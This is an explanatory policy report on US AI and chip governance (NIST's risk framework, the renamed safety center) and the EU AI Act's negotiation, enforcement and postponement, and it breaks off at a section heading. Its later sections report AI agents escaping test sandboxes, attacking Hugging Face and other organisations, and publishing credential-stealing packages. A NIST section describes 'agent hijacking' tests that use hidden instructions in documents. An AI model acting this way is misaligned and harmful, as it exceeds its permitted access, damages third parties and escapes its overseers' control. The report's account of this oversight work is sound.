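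Commerce justified the cancellation by citing the Justice Department's conclusion that Commerce had set up Natcast unlawfully. Federal law bars an agency from setting up a corporation to act as an agency unless Congress has specifically authorised it. The Justice Department had earlier advised that Natcast was lawful, but later decided that its first opinion contained errors. Commerce officials also told GAO that they had changed their approach to the center to fit the current administration's priorities.

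The legal argument may justify closing Natcast, but it doesn't explain why Commerce had no detailed plan to replace it. In April 2026, eight months after the cancellation, Commerce issued a charter to run the center itself. The charter repeats the duties in the statute but gives little detail on how Commerce will carry them out. Congress had required Commerce to involve the Defense and Energy departments and NSF, but by May its officials hadn't contacted any of them about the new center.

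The legal argument doesn't cover the other cancellations either. Commerce ended a $285 million award for an institute on digital models of chip factories because it didn't match the administration's priorities. Congress had allowed such institutes but not required them, so this cancellation was easier to defend legally. The law does require the packaging programme, which develops better ways to connect chips, but Commerce cancelled one of its three $100 million awards and was still deciding in July 2026 what to do with the other two. It also let a required advisory committee lapse.

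Commerce has made three new awards worth $900 million from the research appropriation and announced preliminary awards of about $2 billion for quantum computing. GAO found no explanation in Commerce's public information of how these awards fit the programmes Congress had set up. Rules against withholding appropriated money might not help much here, since Commerce is spending the money, but on different projects.

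The center fared worse than Intel's statutory conditions partly because a government agency, Commerce, was responsible for it. Commerce can demand its money back from Intel, but it faces no comparable penalty for its own delay. None of the requirements GAO lists for the center has a deadline, so Commerce can say it still intends to comply.

NIST has continued the research in its own laboratories, with 64 projects under way in May 2026. GAO recommended that Commerce draw up plans and timelines for the center and the advisory committee, and either proceed with the two packaging awards or plan an alternative. Commerce agreed with all three recommendations. It said it was talking to the packaging companies and would set up a new committee to better meet the law's requirements. GAO wants the work done by August 2027, five years after Congress provided the money.

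## NIST's AI mandate and its safety institute

NIST, which runs the chip subsidy programme, also works on AI safety. In January 2021 Congress ordered it to write a risk-management framework for AI systems. In 2023 the Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute without legislation, as a small team inside NIST that tests AI models. The Trump administration later set out to change both the framework and the institute, so comparing them helps show how much protection a statute gives.

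### The framework Congress ordered

Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to keep the United States ahead in AI. The Act was part of the annual defence law that also created the chip subsidies. Under its key provision, now in the U.S. Code, NIST's director "shall work to develop, and periodically update" a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The deadline was 1 January 2023.

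The framework must offer methods for building trustworthy AI systems, judging whether a system is trustworthy and reducing its risks. It must also define terms such as safety, privacy, fairness and bias. These requirements bind only NIST, since the framework is voluntary and a company can ignore it without breaking this law.

NIST published the framework on 26 January 2023, 25 days late, after holding three workshops and taking comments on a concept paper and two drafts, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which cites the 2020 Act as its source. NSF's ethics duty was similar on paper. Congress gave both agencies 24 months, and both had to consult outsiders and interpret very broad terms. The difficulty of the task is therefore a weaker excuse for NSF than it first appears. A better explanation is that NIST routinely writes voluntary guidance with industry, while NSF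 had no office clearly responsible for ethics.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model, for example, would map which patients a wrong result could hurt, measure how often the model errs for each group, and manage the risk by deciding when a doctor must check the result. Governing means deciding who is responsible for this work.

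Other lawmakers have since given the document more weight than Congress did. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes how state legislatures increasingly point AI companies to it. A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require federal agencies to use it. Any change to NIST's text could therefore alter what a company has to do under a state law that refers to it.

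The CHIPS and Science Act later amended the same section of the Code to allow NIST to set up testbeds, which are controlled environments for studying how AI systems fail or how attackers could exploit them. The wording is that NIST "may" do this, so it could comply without building any. The amendment didn't change the section's authorised sums. In July 2026 NIST launched a platform that uses exclusive data to grade AI models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), but the testbed clause didn't require it to.

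### The revision

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST listed the revised version as future work in a March 2026 presentation and described it as in progress in August. Version 1.0 remains the current text. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency also released a concept note in April 2026 for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure.

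The Act limits what NIST can remove. NIST may drop misinformation and climate change because Congress didn't mention them. Congress did require common definitions of fairness, bias and ethics, so a revision that removed those would conflict with the Act. As with Intel's contract, a new administration can most easily change the parts that officials added themselves.

The duty to update the framework is much weaker, because "periodically" sets no interval. NIST has not issued a second version in almost four years, though it added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. The only revision now under way is the one the White House requested.

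### An institute without a statute

The AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. No law required NIST to have such a body, but the 2020 Act gave the institute's work a legal basis by allowing NIST to support benchmarks for "safety assurance" and sign cooperative research agreements. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute.

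In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Within two weeks the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 30 September NIST's AI page, now titled *Super intelligence*, still listed the framework under its old name.

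The mission changed along with the first name. In March 2026 NIST (2026) gave the center five areas of focus:

- spreading the use of AI through the US economy
- shaping international conditions in favour of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

The last two are about security, and none of the five mentions safety or harm to the public.

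The testing changed less than this list suggests. The center still assesses whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. It leads a task force on these risks that includes the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. Its three agreements with leading AI labs give it access to models before and after release, and waive the terms of service so that its staff can try to break the safeguards.

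The center began its work on "agent hijacking", in which someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will follow them, under its old name. To test this, the staff built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files. They published their first results in January 2025. The center later built a system that repeatedly alters attacks and keeps the strongest, to measure how much effort it takes to hijack each model. The center found Chinese models much easier to hijack than American ones.

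That comparison helps anyone choosing a model, but it also serves the new mission of tracking China. Some of the newer work has little to do with preventing harm. For instance, the Action Plan called for NIST to check whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points.

An agreement with Scale AI has outlasted both of the institute's name changes. The two sides announced it in February 2025, and it produced its first benchmark in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose chemistry as the subject. The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 advanced models on it. The best answered roughly 67% correctly, and most models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could be dangerous. Scale's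 research lead had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

### Leadership and secrecy in 2026

The center's position became less stable in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026). Since then NIST's head has also been the center's acting director.

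The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reports this, describes the center as "tiny" and says it has lost staff. Other parts of NIST still publish. On 9 November its cybersecurity programme released a draft guide to attacks on AI agents (NIST, 2026). The main DualChem results are also public, but Scale announced them, and the test data is withheld so that models can't learn it in advance.

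In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, said the three would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally.

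Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others expect the move to bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because the center now has a part in the administration's plans for testing advanced models before release, which makes its findings more important in practice and gives officials more reason to control them.

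### What Congress paid for

The 2020 Act authorised $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2021, rising each year to $93.7 million in 2025. Congress funds the AI work from a larger research account, so the requested and enacted totals below cover the whole agency. A dash means the figure is missing, not zero.

| Fiscal year | Authorised for AI ($ million) | Requested for all of NIST ($ million) | Enacted for all of NIST ($ million) | AI sums named in the funding deal |
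|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77.4 | – | 1,654 | – |
| 2024 | 85.2 | 1,632 | 1,460 | Up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute |
| 2025 | 93.7 | 1,500 | About 1,460 | – |
| 2026 | None | About 1,360 | 1,850 | At least $55 million for ongoing AI work; up to $10 million for CAISI |

The agency totals can make NIST look better funded than it is because they include earmarks, which are sums for projects that individual members of Congress choose. In 2023 NIST's total was $103 million above the level in the CHIPS and Science Act, but *CHIPS and Science Funding Update* (Hourihan, 2023) found that $395 million of it was earmarks. Without them, NIST was 19% below that level.

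Congress provided the institute's first $10 million in 2024 by letting NIST spend up to that amount from its existing budget, as FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases* explains. A bipartisan group of lawmakers had asked for $10 million in additional funding. Congress also cut NIST's research account, excluding earmarks, from $890 million to $857 million. A congressional aide warned that other research at NIST might lose money as a result.

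The $55 million reported for 2026 comes from the joint explanatory statement, in which appropriators tell agencies how to use the money in a spending law. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement as directing "no less than" $55 million to NIST's "ongoing" AI research and measurement. The figure is therefore a minimum for existing work, within the agency's total, and not a $55 million increase. The spending law directed agencies to follow the statement, so NIST can't treat the minimum as advice. The amount is 41% below what Congress had authorised for 2025, and also below the amount it authorised for 2021.

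The statement then says that "up to" $10 million is to expand NIST's AI efforts through CAISI. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a later request for more funding, describes this as part of the $55 million. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could spend less on the center and still comply with the statement. The maximum is the same as in 2024, although the center has taken on more work since then. The Associated Press puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

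NIST's total funding rose by $392 million in 2026, though some of the increase was earmarks, which the 2025 budget had left out. The administration had wanted to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, but the Senate Appropriations Committee rejected the cut in its version of the bill. In its summary of the final deal, the committee's majority justified NIST's funding on the grounds of US leadership in fields such as AI and quantum science. Competitiveness was a good argument for NIST's budget, and the AI testing benefited from it.

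The budget for fiscal year 2027 is uncertain. The administration has requested $9.7 billion for the whole Commerce Department, down from the $11.1 billion enacted for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

### Two readings of the new name

Some see the institute's 2025 renaming as the end of its safety mission, and the list of focus areas supports that view. An office that is supposed to promote American AI may hesitate to publish a damaging report on an American model, and its published comparisons have been more critical of Chinese models. The White House's instructions for the framework also support this view, since they removed subjects from NIST's view of AI risk without adding any.

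The other reading is that renaming the institute preserved its testing. "Safety" had become associated with the previous administration, and no statute prevented the new one from closing the institute, though nobody can know whether it would have done so if the name had stayed the same. Under its new name, the center kept its agreements with the labs and its national-security tests, and Congress continued to fund it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill to establish the center in law.

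The second reading fits the facts better for roughly the first nine months. In early 2026 the center was still publishing research on AI agents and draft guidance for evaluators, and its tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers are safety work whatever they are called. Its scope did narrow towards national security, which is a loss for anyone worried about unfair or unreliable systems.

The more serious damage, which the new name didn't cause, came later, when the center lost two directors and stopped publishing its reports. This was easier because no law requires the center to exist or specifies who should lead it or what it must publish. A statute would help only if it covered those points. The 2020 Act requires NIST to have a framework and specifies some of its contents, but the White House could still order the rest rewritten.

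Unpublished tests can still prevent harm, because the center shares the results confidentially with the labs so they can improve their safeguards. But outsiders can't check whether the labs act on the results, or whether the center would report a serious problem in an American model that the White House wanted to promote.

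## The EU AI Act negotiations of 2023

The EU's AI Act places binding safety duties on companies, with fines for those that break them, whereas NIST's framework is voluntary. Article 1, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, gives the Act's purpose as improving "the functioning of the internal market" and promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The article also lists support for innovation.

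The final text of the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), includes some practical support for companies. Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. A company that follows the regulator's guidance there in good faith faces no fine under the Act. Small firms get priority access to the sandboxes and lower maximum fines for most breaches. Most free and open-source systems fall outside the Act unless their use is banned, high-risk or subject to transparency rules. Research and testing before release are also exempt, and this exemption became important in 2026.

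The help for industry has also been delayed. Member states now have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The original deadline was August 2026.

### Four provisions compared

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, and trilogue negotiators reached a deal on 9 December.

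| Provision | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text, 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | No rules | Some high-risk duties for general-purpose systems, with details left to the Commission | Risk, data and documentation duties for all models | Documentation and copyright duties for most models; risk duties for the most powerful | Added to the Commission's text; narrower than Parliament's |
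| Filter for listed high-risk uses | None | Exempts systems that are "purely accessory" to a decision | Exempts systems without significant risk, after notice to a regulator | Exempts four kinds of minor task, but never profiling | Commission's scope narrowed |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | None | None | Nearly all organisations using high-risk systems | Mainly public services, credit scoring, and life and health insurance | Added to the Commission's text; narrower than Parliament's |
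| Real-time biometric identification by police | Banned with exceptions | Banned with wider exceptions | Banned outright | Banned with tighter exceptions than the Commission's | Commission's ban kept and tightened; weaker than Parliament's |

The filter exempting some systems from high-risk status is the clearest dilution of the Commission's text. In 2021 the Commission proposed treating every AI system in a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or credit, as high-risk. The Council wanted to exempt systems whose output plays only a minor part in a decision, according to eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament's version also allowed exemptions, but it required a company claiming one to notify a national regulator, which would have three months to object.

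Under the final text, a listed system is exempt from high-risk status if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past human decisions, or prepares material for a later assessment. Software that puts CVs into a common format would probably qualify, but software that ranks the applicants would not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. The company makes this judgement itself, records its reasons and registers the system in an EU database.

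There is a good case for some filter, since the Commission's text would have put the formatting tool under the same duties as the ranking tool. The weakness is that companies judge their own products, and no regulator has to review their claims. Parliament's version would have required that review.

Parliament introduced the fundamental-rights impact assessment, in which an organisation works out whom a high-risk system could harm, and what to do about it, before using the system. Parliament also wanted larger organisations to give outside groups six weeks to respond. The final text drops this consultation and exempts most private users from the assessment. A public hospital may therefore have to do an assessment when a private employer using hiring software does not.

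Real-time biometric identification includes comparing faces in a crowd with a police watchlist as people walk past a camera. *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) reports that Parliament voted to ban it in public spaces and to limit later searches of recorded footage to serious crimes, with a judge's approval. The final text allows police to use live identification to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes.

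Parliament lost its outright ban, but the final rules are stricter than the Commission's proposal. Police may search for suspects in 16 types of crime, down from 32, and the crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three. Police must also complete a fundamental-rights assessment. The narrower ban has applied since February 2025, but the filter and the wider impact-assessment duty are part of the high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed.

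### The dispute over foundation models

A foundation model is a large AI model that companies can adapt to many tasks. The Commission's proposal regulated AI systems by their intended use, which worked for a credit-scoring tool but not for a model that can write code, give medical advice or draft a letter. OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted its position. The Council had already added a section on general-purpose AI, but left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements would apply to those systems.

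Parliament put its duties directly in the law, in Article 28b of the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Before releasing a foundation model, its provider would have had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with help from independent experts
- check whether the training data was suitable and whether it was biased
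- test the model's performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity throughout development
- write instructions for companies building on the model, and register it in an EU database

Providers of models that generate text or images would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. These duties covered every provider, including start-ups and open-source developers.

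During the trilogue, negotiators moved towards a tiered approach, with stricter duties only for the most powerful models. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* describes this approach as already agreed when the three governments objected. In November 2023, members of Parliament walked out of a meeting with the member states over the issue.

On 18 November 2023, Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. The paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities, its limits, and its results on tests for bias and security. A governance body could check the cards, but developers would face no penalties at first. Lawmakers could add penalties later, but only if developers repeatedly broke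 the transparency rules, and only after an observation period and an impact assessment.

The governments mainly argued that risk comes from how people use AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than the technology itself. This makes sense for many harms. The same model can write harmless product descriptions and unfairly reject job applicants, and the employer knows more about the hiring process than the model's developer does.

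But some dangers come from the model itself, such as the ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't retrain it or see how the developer trained it. If the law regulated only applications, that company could be responsible for faults it couldn't fix. The rule could hurt many of the European firms it was meant to help.

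France and Germany also had particular companies to protect. Mistral, in Paris, and Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, were building foundation models to compete with American labs, and both pressed for lighter rules. Evaluations and outside experts don't cost proportionally less for a smaller company, so complying with Article 28b would have taken a larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. Supporters of the two companies feared that Europe would be regulating a technology it had to buy from abroad.

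This was a reasonable objection to Parliament's text, but a weaker one to the tiered plan, which would have spared smaller models the strictest duties. The three governments still opposed tiers. According to a Reuters report carried in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), they argued that if the rules bound only the big, mostly American providers, customers might trust the smaller European ones less. The report attributes the proposal to bind only big providers to Parliament, although Parliament's Article 28b applied to all providers.

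Critics saw the paper as a way to avoid regulation. ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reported that Amnesty International head Agnès Callamard called the choice between innovation and regulation a false dichotomy. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had already mentioned leaving the rules out of the Act and settling them later through implementing measures as a possible solution. He added that delegating was "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

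### Two tiers and a threshold

The December deal kept the duties in the law and split them into two tiers. The final text calls foundation models general-purpose AI models. Every provider of these models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model is in the upper tier.

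The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". Providers of these models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and other cyberattacks, and evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) computing operations.

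A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns and tokens are fragments of text. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, had a version of that size trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so it fell short by a factor of about 12. Very few models were above the line when negotiators chose it. By outside estimates GPT-4 was one of them, while Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's models were well below.

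Compute is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount. The Act therefore lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and lets the Commission place a smaller model in the upper tier or change the threshold without a new law.

All of this is a gain over the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no rules for foundation models. But the final text substantially dilutes Article 28b, because most models lost their risk-reduction, testing and data-quality duties, and providers are no longer legally required to involve independent experts. The two texts are closer for the most powerful models, since the final text added incident reporting. It also raised the maximum fine for these duties from the 2% of worldwide turnover in Parliament's text to 3%, and gave enforcement to the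 Commission instead of national authorities.

The three governments got less than they asked for. They had opposed tiers and immediate penalties, and the Act has tiers and fines, although the fines started a year after the duties. Their influence is easier to see in the lower tier, where the documentation duties resemble the model cards they proposed, and in the code of practice that fills in the details.

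The case for protecting European champions also looked weaker within months. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company. Some members of Parliament asked whether the lobbying had served European independence. The investment was small and doesn't prove that the original argument was insincere.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. The Act defined them broadly, so it called for a Code of Practice explaining how companies could meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. It was due in May 2025 and came out on 10 July, before the duties applied. The Commission could have written common rules itself if the Code had failed, so companies had little to gain by stalling the drafting.

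The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission considers those risks to include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

More than twenty companies have signed the code of practice, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse still have the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way. This is the main difference from the codes of conduct the three governments wanted, which would have carried no immediate penalties.

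The Commission promises signatories of the Code "increased trust" and says it will focus on whether they follow it. Signing doesn't bring the presumption of compliance that official European standards do, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

### Enforcement from August 2026

For the first year, companies owed these duties but the Commission couldn't punish breaches. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

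Lawyers disagree about how strong these powers are. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), said the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, cannot restrict a model from the European market. That seems overstated, because Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But if the provider refuses, the penalty is a fine, so Scannell may be right that the Office's power depends on fines.

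Staffing is another limit. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. They have to supervise companies that employ many times that number of engineers.

The Commission quickly used its power to demand information, sending requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide by early September. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, after AI agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

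### The research exemption and the escaped agents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents were involved, 700 of them in the attack. Anthropic later said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but it may not cover these incidents because the models were still being tested.

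The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Braun, Vallery and colleagues (2025), lawyers at WilmerHale, point out that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Legislators wrote in *Recital 25* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) that they included the exemption because the law should support innovation, respect the freedom of science and not undermine research.

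Read literally, the Act imposes no obligations on a company for a model it keeps in its own test environment, however dangerous the model is. Several arguments support the opposite conclusion.

The exemption for testing excludes tests "in real world conditions". An agent that escapes by accident and attacks a live website fits this exclusion poorly. It is acting in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as something a company does to gather data about a system's intended purpose.

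Internal use may also bring a model within the law. The Commission told MLex that using a model internally, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their tests, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each case separately. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) had set out several readings that would cover internal deployment, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) applied the question to the Hugging Face attack. The preamble gives companies a partial defence, since it excludes models used for purely internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

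The model with the largest role in OpenAI's case was an internal one that the company didn't intend to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way and before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that Sol's involvement could bring the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's part in it. If so, whether the Act applied depended on a release date that had nothing to do with the danger, since an attack by the internal model alone might have been exempt.

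Even when the Act clearly covers a model, the provider may not have to report a cyberattack that causes no physical damage. Providers must report "serious incidents", but legislators defined the term for AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added the rules on models. The definition covers deaths, serious injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's guidelines and the Code both include serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts.

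OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, though OpenAI could also have thought the incident too minor to report.

The exemption could also affect where companies take risks. If testing and internal use are exempt, a lab can lawfully keep its most capable model in-house and avoid the duties it would owe on release. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) calls this kind of behaviour "avoision", conduct that may be legal but defeats the law's purpose. Labs also have commercial reasons to keep models private, so the Act is unlikely to be the main reason they do so.

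Removing the exemption would create different problems. According to *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), the exemption is already too narrow for academics, who may become liable when they publish a model alongside a scientific article. LawAI suggests a narrower change, which would require reports on internal models whose actions could have a substantial impact in the EU. Universities could then do most of their work as before, while a lab whose agent broke into a European company would have to report it.

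Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to say how it interprets the exemption. He told MLex that judging each case separately "is not enough for legal certainty", and that the law would need updating if the broad reading proved correct.

The Commission may soon have to decide whether to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the October requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. As of 6 December the Commission had opened neither investigation and was still assessing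 the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

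## The postponement of the EU's high-risk AI rules

The Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 because the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models had taken effect on schedule, but the rules on high-risk AI systems were delayed. From 2 August 2026, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to manage the software's risks, check its training data for bias and design it so that a person could overrule it. Six days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed these duties to December 2027.

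### Why the rules needed standards

The Act requires a hiring tool to be appropriately accurate but gives no figure for how often it may reject a good applicant by mistake. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to supply the detail in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. If a company follows an accepted standard, an authority that doubts its compliance has to prove that the company does not comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

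The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before legislators had settled the text of the Act, with a deadline of April 2025. By then, the standards bodies expected to finish in 2026, according to *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025). The Commission then moved the deadline to August 2026, the same month the duties were due to apply, which left no time for the Commission to review the standards or for companies to adopt them. By September 2025 even the new deadline looked doubtful. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation to member-state officials, projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

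In that presentation, the standards committee attributed the delay to the technical difficulty of the work, the need for consensus among participants from more than 20 countries, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. Commission officials mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). These explanations are compatible, and starting work before the law was final probably added to the delay.

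In October 2025 the standards bodies took emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in public consultation, the bodies would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. This saved time, but companies might have to adapt to a revised standard soon after adopting the first. The law firm CMS reported that some of the standards' drafters thought the faster process would seriously harm the work.

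Governments were late too. Many member states hadn't appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules or the bodies that would certify certain products.

### The competitiveness agenda

The EU addressed the late standards as part of a larger programme, rather than through a short technical fix, because European leaders were already looking for rules to cut.

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States in technology, partly because of overlapping digital rules. A year later he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk stage until the EU better understood its drawbacks.

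Companies made similar demands. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That week a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but the Commission proposed one four months later.

By then the Commission had dropped the AI Liability Directive, a companion to the AI Act that it had proposed in 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. Under the directive, a rejected job applicant who suspected a hiring tool of discrimination could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about the tool. If the applicant showed that the developer or employer had breached a relevant duty, such as one in the AI Act, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach affected the tool's decision. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement.

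Member states must apply the EU's updated Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026. It covers defective software that causes injury, property damage or loss of data, but not discrimination. Withdrawing the AI Liability Directive was much easier than changing the AI Act. It was only a proposal, so the Commission could withdraw it alone, whereas postponing the high-risk duties required votes in Parliament and the Council.

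### Eight months from proposal to law

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* on 19 November 2025. In the explanatory memorandum, it presented the late standards and missing authorities as threats to the Act's success, and the changes as part of its plan to strengthen competitiveness. It estimated that the changes would save businesses, governments and the public €297 million to €433 million.

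The delay in the standards justified only part of the package. The Commission also wanted to end two requirements that did not depend on standards. One was companies' duty to promote AI literacy among their staff, which had applied since February 2025. The other was the registration of systems that companies had exempted from high-risk status.

The Commission didn't prepare an impact assessment. It argued that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. That argument is hard to accept, since legislators later considered several other options for the dates, registration and AI literacy.

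More than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions had already called the Commission's wider plans to loosen digital rules a historic rollback of digital rights. The EU's data-protection authorities took a more moderate position in a joint opinion (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They supported efforts to solve practical problems but insisted that simplification must not weaken fundamental rights. They accepted that some reasons for the delay might be "at least partially objective". They also wanted companies to keep their AI literacy duty.

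The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a dispute over AI in regulated products delayed them. They reached agreement on 7 May. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The AI Act itself had taken more than three years. All sides had a reason to settle quickly, because without a deal by 2 August the original duties would have applied with no accepted standards.

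### Fixed dates instead of a trigger

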